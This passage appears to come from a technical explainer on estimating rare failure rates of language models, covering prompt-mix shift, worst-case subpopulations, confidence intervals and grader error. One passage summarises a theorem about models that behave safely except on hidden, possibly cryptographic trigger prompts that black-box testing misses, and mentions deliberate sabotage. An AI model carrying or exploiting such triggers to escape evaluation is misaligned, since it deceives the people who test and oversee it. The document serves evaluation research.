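The same limits put Model D's failure rate between 7.8 and 43.1 per 100,000, which overlaps almost completely with Model C's range. From the two ranges alone, the data may seem unable to separate the models, since subtracting opposite ends puts C minus D anywhere from −33.35 to 36.5.

But that subtraction sets Model C's failures on its easiest mix against Model D's on its hardest. If both models would receive the same traffic, the difference between them is

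C minus D = Σ wᵢ · (fᵢ for C − fᵢ for D),

and the developer can solve the linear programme for this sum directly, using the last column of the table. The lowest value comes from 94% general chat, 5% health and 1% adversarial, and the highest from 50% general chat, 35% coding and 15% health:

0.94 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 − 0.01 × 400 = −2.06

0.50 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.25.

The range for the difference is 7.31 wide, compared with about 35 for each model's own rate. More adversarial traffic raises both models' failure rates, so most of the increase cancels out in the difference. Raising the adversarial share from 0 to 1% adds roughly 20 failures per 100,000 for Model C and 24 for Model D, so the difference changes by only about 4.

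In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) defines the gap between two systems in the same way, as a weighted sum of differences within categories, with both systems tested on the same items. To show that one system is better under every mix in a set, Hait checks only the corners of the set, the mixes where enough limits are met exactly to fix every category's share. The limits in the table produce eight corners. Model D fails less often at five of them, including all four with no adversarial traffic, and Model C fails less often at the other three, so neither model is better under every allowed mix.

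The comparison depends mostly on the adversarial share, a. The smallest possible value of C minus D is 1.95 − 401a, which is positive when a is below about 0.49%. Below that threshold, Model D certainly fails less often, whatever the rest of the mix within the limits. Model C would be certain to fail less often only if adversarial prompts exceeded about 1.3% of traffic, which the 1% cap rules out. An auditor choosing between the models can therefore focus on whether the adversarial share is below about 0.49%, and may be able to find out without knowing whether either model fails 10 or 40 times per 100,000.

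The comparison depends on the two models receiving the same mix, which might not happen in practice. A model's earlier responses in a conversation affect which prompts it gets next, and a model with a reputation for being easy to trick may attract people who want to trick it. If Model D drew just 0.1 percentage points more adversarial traffic than Model C, its failure rate would rise by about 2.4 per 100,000. On a mix that was otherwise 95% general chat and 5% health, this would turn Model D's lead of 1.95 per 100,000 into a small deficit.

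### Changes inside a category

The mix of prompts within a category can also change, which can change the category's failure rate. Setting limits on the density ratio can account for this. The density ratio is how many times more common a kind of prompt is in actual use than in the graded sample.

Let S(h) be the proportion of the graded sample that consists of prompt h. As before, D(h) is its proportion in use and p(h) is the chance that the model fails on it. The density ratio is r(h) = D(h) / S(h), and

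failure rate in use = Σ S(h) · r(h) · p(h).

The ratios must average 1 over the sample, because the proportions in use add up to 1. Suppose every ratio lies between a and b. The failure rate is highest when the prompts most likely to cause a failure all have the ratio b and the rest have a. If t is the share of the sample with ratio b, then b · t + a · (1 − t) = 1, which gives

t = (1 − a) / (b − a).

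The top of the range is then

a × (average failure rate in the sample) + (1 − a) × (average over the worst t of the sample).

For the bottom, replace the worst t of the sample with the t that fails least.

Model A from the earlier crisis example failed on 10 in 100,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 in 100,000 crisis prompts. If 1% of the graded sample were crisis prompts, the model's average failure rate on the sample would be 19.9 per 100,000. If the ratios range from 0.2 to 5, any prompt could be up to five times rarer or five times more common in use than in the sample. Crisis prompts could then make up 0.2% to 5% of traffic, and the failure rate would be about 12 to 60 per 100,000.

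Applying the same ratios to graded responses instead of prompts would give a wider range. If each failed response could be five times rarer or five times more common, the rate could be anything from about 4 to 100 in 100,000. This calculation treats Model A's failure rate on ordinary prompts as if it could rise too, from 10 in 100,000 to about 50. A change in the prompt mix cannot do that, because the model fails on 10 in 100,000 ordinary prompts however many of them arrive.

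A tester who grades one response per prompt can easily make this mistake, because sorting a list of successes and failures from worst to best sorts the prompts by outcome rather than by chance of failure. To get the narrower range, the tester has to estimate each prompt's chance of failure, either by running it many times or by pooling similar prompts. The wider range is appropriate when the model may behave differently in use, for instance because it will have new tools.

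Choosing a and b requires evidence. A developer could compare the prompt mix in two past periods to see how much the shares changed, though ratios from recent traffic would be a poor guide to how much that traffic differs from old public chats. Category totals can also hide changes within a category. Health prompts might stay at 10% of traffic while questions about one new drug became twenty times as common, and an upper limit of 5 would then be wrong for those questions.

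### Worst-case subpopulations

Many people would find it easier to choose the smallest share of users they care about than to choose a density ratio. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) finds the subpopulation with the highest average loss among all those that make up at least a share α of the data, where loss is any measure of error. This is the density-ratio bound with a = 0 and b = 1/α. The share t then equals α, and the top of the range is the average over the worst α of the sample, which financial analysts call conditional value-at-risk.

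For Model A, the worst average for any group that makes up at least 20% of the sample is 59.5 failures per 100,000, because a group of 20% could contain all the crisis prompts and so have five times the usual share of them. Li and colleagues also look for the smallest group size at which the worst case is still acceptable. If the limit were 100 failures per 100,000, every group that made up at least 11% of the sample would be within it for Model A, but a smaller group might exceed it.

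The result depends heavily on which attributes define a group. If they include the outcome, a group can contain only failures, which is the reweighting of responses described above. If language is the only attribute and crisis prompts are equally common in every language, the worst case for Model A is its average of 19.9. A low worst case may therefore mean that the analyst left out an attribute that affects the failure rate.

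Li and colleagues tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using records of 4,788 patients. They defined groups by everything known about the patients, including age, race and genetic markers. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives even on small groups, but for the worst 5% of patients the models' loss was as much as six times the average.

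A second test checked whether worst-case performance on older data predicts performance on later data. Li and colleagues compared four models that classify land use in satellite images, all with about 60% accuracy on images from 2013 or earlier. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on those images, but a model based on OpenAI's CLIP did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model classified 56% correctly and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it classified 38% correctly and the others 31% to 33%. Worst-case performance on the older images had identified the model that did better later, but Li and colleagues had included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust to such changes.

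Sometimes part of the mix is known and should stay fixed. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) let analysts hold the distribution of chosen variables fixed. They tested how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered different tests for the same patients. An unrestricted search for the worst group also changed the patients' ages substantially, so they fixed the patient population and let only the test orders vary. A chatbot developer who knows the share of messages in each language could likewise fix those shares and look for the worst mix of topics within each language. Li and colleagues dispute the proof behind the estimator, but their objection concerns how accurately it estimates the worst case from a finite sample, not how the worst case is defined.

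The worst group of a given size may also be one that could never occur. In a medical example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022), the worst 20% subpopulations correspond to a hospital that always tests healthy patients and never tests sick ones. Thams, Oberst and Sontag prefer to describe a change with a few interpretable numbers, such as the odds that a doctor orders a test, and to limit how far those numbers can move. For Model A, an analyst might assume that the odds of a crisis prompt could rise or fall by a factor of at most 3. Crisis prompts would then be between about 0.3% and 2.9% of traffic, and the failure rate would be between about 13 and 39 per 100,000. This range is narrower than 12 to 60 because the assumption is stronger. The assumption also keeps the mix of ordinary prompts fixed, which is harmless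 here only because Model A fails equally often on all of them.

### Test profiles and use profiles in software

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They call the mix of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that statistical testing is correct only if each test case is as likely to come up in testing as in operation. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that the exact profile is difficult or impossible to know before release, and that the best testing plan for one profile can do badly under another.

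Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, bound the failure rate when the operational profile differs from the test profile. Their main example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Each occasion on which it has to act is a demand, and engineers correct and retest the software if it fails even once in testing. If N independent tests produce no failures and the profiles match, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. If the profiles differ, Bishop and Povyakalo multiply that limit by the largest ratio of operational to test density for any class of demand.

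In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which gives an upper limit of about 100 failures per 100,000 demands. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, come from the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands in use, its density ratio is 51, and the simple formula raises the limit to about 5,090 per 100,000. An exact calculation gives 4,010. The limit rises so much because six passes are weak evidence. A system that failed on 39% of demands in that class would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six tests.

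The remedy takes fairly few extra tests. With 300 more on the rare class, the limit under the changed profile falls from 4,010 to about 223. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes increases the original total by half and keeps the limit at about 100, as long as no class's share rises by more than 10 percentage points.

The zero-failure formula could apply to a severe failure that testers have looked for and never found, if the tests are independent and the graders recognise every failure. It does not fit the rates of Models C and D, which come from observed failures. In either case, the number of tests in a category should reflect how common that category might become, so a category that made up 0.2% of last year's traffic may need far more than 0.2% of the tests.

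### Benchmarks that differ from use in difficulty

Another approach measures how far apart the test prompts and the prompts in use are, without requiring them to be the same prompts. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each benchmark question on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. They then calculate how far, on average, the questions would have to move along the scale to match the spread of difficulty that the evaluator cares about. This average is the Wasserstein distance, W. If the gap between two models' scores changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then

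|gap on the benchmark − gap on the intended mix| ≤ L × W.

Suppose W is 0.10, and the gap between two models can change by at most 5 percentage points for every 0.1 of difficulty, so that L is 0.5. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the intended mix by at most 5 percentage points. A model that leads by 8 points on the benchmark therefore leads by 3 to 13 points on the intended mix, so it still ranks higher.

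Sun and colleagues compared the spread of difficulty in 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread and found a distance of 0.10 or more for 10 of them. They chose an even spread as a neutral default, so the distances do not measure how far these benchmarks are from real traffic.

The bound is usually too loose for rare failures. Five percentage points is 5,000 per 100,000, which is larger than any rate in the table for Models C and D. A developer could use the bound only with good evidence that L is tiny, but L is large when failures cluster in a few kinds of prompt.

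Gaps in the scale cause a different problem. Sun and colleagues prove that when a benchmark has a gap at least as wide as the stretch of difficulty over which a model has improved, in the worst case no test can detect the improvement better than chance, however many times someone reruns the existing questions. The same is true if the model has become worse.

### Prompts absent from every sample

If a kind of prompt appears in use but not in any graded sample, S(h) is zero, the density ratio has no upper limit, and reweighting cannot supply a failure rate for that kind of prompt. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department data, which cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never happen in an emergency department. Thams and colleagues likewise consider only shifts involving situations that already appear in the data.

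An analyst who assumes nothing about these prompts has to allow for all of them failing. If they make up a share m of traffic, then

(1 − m) × (bottom of the range for tested kinds) ≤ failure rate ≤ (1 − m) × (top of that range) + m.

For Model A, with density ratios from 0.2 to 5, the range for tested kinds of prompts was about 12 to 60 per 100,000. If 1% of traffic were of kinds absent from the sample, the overall range would be about 12 to 1,059. An absent share of 0.1% would raise the top to about 159. As with unseen traffic, capping the failure rate for absent prompts lowers the top of the range. With a cap of 2,000 per 100,000 and an absent share of 1%, it falls to about 79.

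Deciding which prompts are absent from the sample takes some judgement. Almost no long conversation exactly matches an earlier one, so a strict comparison would count almost all traffic as absent. Analysts avoid this by assuming that similar prompts fail at similar rates, whether they sort prompts into categories or place them on a scale of difficulty. This assumption is reasonable for two ordinary questions about headaches, but it fails if a small change in wording makes the model behave quite differently.

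Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies that case. Black-box evaluation means judging a model only by its responses to prompts. Srivastava supposes that a model behaves safely except on certain trigger prompts, which make up at most a share ε of the test distribution but at least a share δ of traffic in use. Let L now stand for how much higher the failure rate is on triggers than elsewhere. Srivastava proves that for an evaluator who draws m prompts at random from the test distribution, with m now the number of tests, the expected error in the estimated failure rate is, in the worst case, at least

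(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If triggers never appear in the test distribution, ε is zero and the second factor is always 1, so more tests do not reduce the minimum error. This agrees with the range for absent prompts. Suppose triggers are 1% of use, one model fails on all of them, and another never fails. The two models give identical test results, but their failure rates in use differ by 1,000 per 100,000, so any figure the evaluator reports is wrong by at least 500 per 100,000 for one of them. Srivastava's formula gives a minimum error of 250, which is correct but weaker than the 500 from this simpler argument.

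The theorem adds more when triggers are very rare in testing but not absent. If they make up one in a million test prompts and 1% of prompts in use, their density ratio is 10,000. After 100,000 tests, the minimum error is still about 226 per 100,000, because the evaluator has probably not seen a trigger. After 3 million tests, it falls to about 12 per 100,000. More data of the same kind therefore helps, at least if the evaluator knows how much more common triggers are in use. This makes it a sampling problem rather than a limit on identification, although few evaluators could run enough tests to solve it.

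Srivastava's result concerns the worst case among all models that fit the description, and it does not show that released models contain such triggers. It is also much weaker for evaluators who choose their own prompts. Srivastava's proof for them scatters triggers at random among all possible prompts, so the triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing, and the minimum error is proportional to ε instead of δ. To keep triggers common in use but hidden from such an evaluator, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic trigger that only someone with a secret key can set off. An ordinary gap in coverage need not take that form, though deliberate sabotage might. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who lives with snow, and a tester who thinks of snow can test the car in it.

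## Adding sampling error and grading error to the range

The ranges so far have mostly treated failure rates in graded traffic as exact. But a developer grades a finite sample, and the person or model doing the grading makes mistakes. Sampling error and grading error both widen the range, and a larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

### Sampling error in the seen rate

Suppose the developer in the running example grades 100,000 messages drawn at random from the 80% of traffic it can see and finds 40 failures. The exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) for the seen rate is about 29 to 54 per 100,000. A sample of this size would contain 40 or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time if the rate were at the top of the interval, and 40 or more only 2.5% of the time if it were at the bottom.

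If the sample contains no failures, only an upper limit is needed, and the 3/n limit quoted earlier for reactor software follows from a short calculation. A model with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

The limit is about 3 per 100,000 after 100,000 clean trials, but 45% after five clean responses to a single prompt, which provide almost no information about that prompt's failure rate. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on a small Qwen model, then 150 times each in a separate run. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first run, 16% failed at least once in the second. The average failure rate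 across all prompts hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. A few responses to each of many prompts can therefore give a good estimate of the average while leaving the rates for individual prompts very uncertain.

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. Messages from the same conversation tend to fail together, and so do test prompts written from the same template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey sampling. If trials come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten messages from each conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the interval for the developer's 40 failures widens to roughly 23 to 57 per 100,000.

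Kaur also cites a published figure that is hard to interpret for this reason. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for that rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

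The interval and the 3/n limit apply only to the mix of prompts the developer sampled. Applying them to a different mix requires a further assumption, such as a cap on the density ratio.

### A confidence interval for a range

When unseen traffic fails between 0 and 5 times as often as seen traffic, the overall rate lies between 0.8 and 1.8 times the seen rate. If the seen rate were exactly 40 per 100,000, the overall rate would be between 32 and 72 per 100,000. But 40 is only an estimate, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 6.3. Multiplying the standard error by the same factors gives 5.1 at the bottom of the range and 11.4 at the top.

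The obvious way to allow for this is to extend each end of the range by 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary 95% interval, which gives 22 to 94. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that this interval is usually wider than necessary. It is designed to cover the whole identified range 95% of the time, but most readers want an interval that covers the true rate 95% of the time, wherever in the range that rate falls.

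Suppose the true overall rate is at the top of the range. The interval misses it only if chance makes the estimated top much too low. An error in the estimated bottom doesn't matter, because the bottom is far below the true rate. The developer can therefore allow the whole 5% chance of a miss on one side, which gives a multiplier of 1.645. The same argument applies if the true rate is at the bottom, and the interval is even less likely to miss a rate in the middle.

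This reasoning fails when the range is narrow. If it shrinks to a single point, the interval can miss on either side, and a multiplier of 1.645 would give a 5% chance of each, or 10% in total. The multiplier then has to be 1.96, which allows 2.5% on each side. Imbens and Manski's multiplier C moves between the two values according to the equation

Φ(C + Δ/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Δ is the estimated width of the range, σ is the larger of the two standard errors and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table applies it to three assumptions about unseen traffic.

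| Unseen traffic fails | Identified range, per 100,000 | Δ/σ | Multiplier | 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as seen traffic | 40 | 0 | 1.96 | 28 to 52 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 times as often | 38 to 42 | 0.6 | 1.74 | 28 to 54 |
| 0 to 5 times as often | 32 to 72 | 3.5 | 1.645 | 24 to 91 |

The first interval differs slightly from the exact one of 29 to 54 because the equation relies on a normal approximation.

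With a million graded messages and 400 failures, the last interval would narrow from 24–91 to 29–78. With 100 million messages and the same failure rate, it would be 31.7–72.6, almost the same as the identified range.

### What a test with no failures can establish

The 3/n rule gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible. Kaur instead calculates how much a clean test should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p, as it might be if a developer claimed to have halved it. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a clean test multiplies the odds that the rate is p. For small p, this ratio is about e^(−np/2), so as failures become rarer it approaches 1, the value at which a clean test provides no evidence.

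Kaur works through the case of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Higher of the two rates, per 100,000 | Chance of a clean test at that rate | Factor applied to the odds | Clean trials needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 138 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1,386 |
| 10 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 13,862 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 138,629 |

If an evaluator starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely, a clean test lowers the probability of the higher one to about 7% in the first row and 44% in the second. So 520 prompts are plenty to test for a kind of failure that might happen once in 100 responses, but nearly useless for one that might happen once in 10,000. If none of the 520 prompts produces a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 570 per 100,000, or one in 174. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish that limit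 instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful outputs.

The last column implies that with at most 100,000 independent trials, a test with no failures cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000. At 1.4, the test would come out clean about 25% of the time, and at half that rate about 50% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is one half. A clean test of that size can cut the odds tenfold only if the higher rate is at least 4.6 per 100,000. Kaur derives the evidence needed from how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs to cut them a hundredfold. If the higher rate is 100 per 100,000, this takes 9,204 clean trials.

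Kaur also compares a clean test with a test that finds one failure. With 520 prompts, one failure is the stronger evidence if the higher rate is below about 133 per 100,000, and the clean test is stronger above that. If the higher rate is 1,000 per 100,000, the clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure. But both results are then evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

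The boundary applies to fixed lists of prompts. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can provide much more evidence per attempt. Kaur supposes that a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 100 prompts per 100,000 and acceptable ones on 50. Kaur's figures are invented, and to get real ones a laboratory would have to run its campaign against a reference model that it knows to be unsafe. The campaign would also test only whether someone can make the model fail, without measuring how often it fails in ordinary use.

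To see how far benchmark prompts are from ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts' similarity scores were more than three times as high with one another as with the chats. Similarity based on shared words was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the chats. A neural measure of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

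This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, though few people would have claimed that they do. As Kaur acknowledges, it doesn't show how much they differ from real attacks, since an adversarial benchmark could be unlike everyday chat but still resemble what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would answer this question. The comparison also used only first messages, so it leaves out the conversation history that can weaken a model's safeguards. A similarity score also can't be converted into a density ratio or a failure rate. Two randomly chosen ordinary chats may also have little in common, so a low score partly reflects how many subjects people discuss.

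### Errors made by the grader

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true failure rate in seen traffic is p, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first term counts failures that the grader catches and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives

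p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 40 of every 100,000 seen messages, and the developer knows only that its specificity is between 99.98% and 100% and its sensitivity is between 60% and 100%. The true failure rate in seen traffic is lowest if specificity is 99.98% and sensitivity is 100%. In that case, about 20 of the 40 flags are false alarms, and the true rate is about 20 per 100,000. The true rate is highest if there are no false alarms and the grader catches only 60% of failures, which gives 40 / 0.6, or about 67 per 100,000. If the unseen 20% of traffic fails between 0 and 5 times as often as seen traffic, the overall rate is between 0.8 × 20 = 16 and about 1.8 × 67, or 120, per 100,000.

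The Imbens–Manski method can then add sampling error to the range. The table starts from the range for unseen traffic alone and assumes a sample of 100,000 messages wherever it includes sampling error.

| Sources of uncertainty allowed for | Overall failure rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unseen traffic | 32 to 72 |
| Unseen traffic and sampling error | 24 to 91 |
| Unseen traffic and grading error | 16 to 120 |
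| Unseen traffic, sampling error and grading error | 8 to 151 |

A sample 100 times larger would narrow the last range to about 15 to 123. After that, only a better grader, or better evidence about the existing one, would make much difference to the seen rate. The last row also treats the limits on sensitivity and specificity as certain. If the developer estimated them from a sample, they also have confidence intervals, and the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is higher than 5% unless the developer uses a higher confidence level for each.

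When failures are rare, a small drop in specificity can greatly change the estimated failure rate. At a specificity of 99.96%, false alarms could account for all 40 flags, and the true rate might be zero. At 99%, the grader would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 acceptable responses, far more than the number of real failures. By the 3/n rule, showing that specificity is at least 99.98% requires about 15,000 acceptable responses without a false alarm. Sensitivity has to be measured on known failures. If the grader flagged 70 out of 100 of them, the 95% interval would be about 60% to 79%. But known failures are usually the ones that somebody noticed, so the grader may do worse on subtle ones.

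A real grader can be far from these figures. Broadwater and Broadwater used an automated grader, and one of them scored 200 responses by hand without seeing its labels. The grader caught 76.0% of the failures, and 81.1% of the responses it flagged were real failures. With the overall agreement of 80%, these percentages imply that it wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable responses, a specificity of about 84%. That may be tolerable for a benchmark on which models fail often, but a grader like that could not measure a rate of 40 per 100,000.

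The grader would probably do better on ordinary traffic, where most responses are plainly harmless, than on responses to a safety benchmark. Its specificity and sensitivity, like the failure rate, are averages over a mix of prompts. A developer who measures them on one mix and applies them to another is assuming they are the same on both, and should widen the limits to allow for a possible difference.

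### Agreement among model graders

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that agreement among several models grading the same response does not by itself narrow the range at all. Developers may be tempted to rely on such agreement because checking a grader against human judgement is expensive.

Suppose three models all flag the same 40 of 100,000 responses and pass the rest. The same votes could arise if those 40 are the only failures, if all three models missed another 1,000 failures, or if all 40 are false alarms caused by a shared misunderstanding. More generally, the votes on failures could follow the same pattern as the votes on acceptable responses, in which case the graders would be useless and any failure rate from 0 to 100% would fit the data. Assuming that failures get at least as many flags on average as acceptable responses doesn't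 rule this out, because the two patterns could still be equal.

More responses do not help either. Chen and colleagues show that if a method uses only the votes, always produces an interval and guarantees 95% coverage whatever the truth is, that interval must be the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. Their method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Chen and colleagues reject this assumption for language models, which share training data and are sometimes trained on one another's output. Their data support their view. They used 1,000 responses that experts had judged toxic or not, along with labels from three models.

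| Model | Share of toxic responses flagged | Share of non-toxic responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.2% | 84.9% |
| Claude-2 | 34.5% | 86.3% |

If the models erred independently, all three would miss about 4.5% of toxic responses and wrongly flag about 0.3% of non-toxic ones. In fact, all three missed 14.2% and wrongly flagged 4.3%. An analyst who treated three matching votes as independent would have been far too confident in the result.

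Outside calibration is what narrows the range. If evidence from elsewhere shows that a grader's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(flagged rate + b − 1) / b ≤ failure rate ≤ flagged rate / a,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative and 100% as the upper limit if the right side exceeds it. With a flagged rate of 40 per 100,000, a of 60% and b of 99.98%, this gives 20 to 67 again. Chen and colleagues prove that the bounds are sharp for a grader that answers yes or no. With several graders, the analyst can intersect their ranges, however strongly the graders' errors are related.

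In the toxicity data, GPT-4's labels put the share of toxic responses between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the experts' figure was 65.0%. Adding the other two models did not narrow the range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate and its range lay inside theirs. Replacing each sensitivity and specificity with a lower confidence limit widened the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. When Chen and colleagues kept only the number of models that flagged each response, not which ones, the original range grew to 34.8% to 73.1%. A developer who uses several graders should therefore store each grader's answers separately.

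These ranges were informative because toxic responses were common. With a specificity of 87%, the lower limit is zero whenever a grader flags fewer than 13% of responses, so for rare failures the same calibration would give only an upper limit.

Reviewers can also estimate the number of failures directly by checking flagged and unflagged messages separately. Suppose they read all 40 flagged messages in a sample of 100,000 and confirm 30 as failures. They then read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages and find no failures. By the 3/n rule, the grader missed at most about 30 failures per 100,000 unflagged messages, so the sample contains between 30 and about 60 failures. Reviewers read 10,040 messages instead of 100,000, and they don't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity in advance.

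### A single estimate from limits on grader error

Researchers can also use limits on grader error to produce a point estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start with a small set of responses graded by both people and a model, and a much larger set graded only by the model. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make all these labels most probable, while keeping the sensitivity and false-alarm rate within set limits.

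The limits serve a different purpose here than in Chen and colleagues' bounds. Shen and colleagues assume that both sets of responses come from the same distribution, so an unlimited number of human labels would reveal the failure rate even without the limits. The limits are there to stop a small human sample from producing wild estimates. Without human labels, the likelihood could not identify a single rate. In the example above, every true rate from 20 to 67 per 100,000 fits the data equally well, because each can be paired with a sensitivity and specificity that predict exactly 40 flags.

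Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased if the limits exclude the grader's true error rates. They accept some bias in return for less random variation. On simulated and real evaluation tasks, the method cut the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that groups responses by the grader's confidence cut the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

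This may be a good trade-off for a single figure, but the limits are not suitable for a range meant to contain the true value. Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human-graded set as 75% intervals, which are expected to miss the true value about a quarter of the time. An earlier paper on the method, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, instead took the limits from existing knowledge of how well graders perform, which is closer to the outside calibration that Chen and colleagues recommend.

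Rare failures also make the grader's sensitivity hard to estimate. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000, a set of 1,000 human-graded responses has about a 67% chance of containing no failures, and therefore no information about sensitivity. The method starts by treating every sensitivity as equally likely, so in that case a 75% interval with equal tails would run from 12.5% to 87.5%, whatever the grader's true sensitivity. A developer would need to collect known failures separately, and those failures would no longer be a random sample of the traffic.

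### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Some failures are so rare that even a large random sample will probably contain none. Several recent methods are meant to measure how often these failures occur with fewer trials, and each relies on an assumption about the prompt mix.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate the rate of failures that a developer has made rare by further training. They compare the model's word probabilities before and after that training, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction, past those of the original model, until failures become common. They measure the failure rate there, estimate how fast its logarithm changes as the shift gets smaller, and extend that trend in a straight line back to the real model, where the shift is zero. For example, if 10% of responses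 failed at a shift of four units and the rate fell tenfold with each unit removed, the estimated rate for the real model would be 1 in 100,000.

In tests on versions of a small Qwen model, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates Reichherzer and colleagues got by direct counting. Each estimate used about 1,000 graded responses, plus some ungraded ones, while direct counting could take hundreds of thousands. Of the other four, one was about an eighth of the counted rate and another was five times too high.

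The method estimates the chance of failure on a given prompt or distribution of prompts, but not how often users send those prompts. All the tests used fixed prompts that asked for short pieces of code. A developer could widen each estimate to allow for the method's errors and then use it as a category's failure rate when calculating a range, but would still need limits on each category's share of prompts.

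Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), search across prompts instead. They generate school maths problems by putting different numbers into fixed templates, and find that a few combinations cause most of the errors. In one template, about 82% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from certain values, such as those that made it multiply 35 by 43. Sampling those values more often, and correcting for the oversampling, reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156. Plain random sampling would need about ten million trials to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

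The estimated rate weights every combination of numbers equally, but people's questions are not spread so evenly. The clustering of failures makes the method efficient, but it also makes the estimate sensitive to the prompt mix. If the values behind 82% of the failures were rare in the test but ten times as common in use, the failure rate would be about eight times as high.

Other failures are of a kind that nobody has thought to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session with a model will contain a new kind of failure. The idea comes from a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The more often testing still turns up new kinds of failure, the more kinds probably remain unseen. Li, Hays and colleagues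 calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

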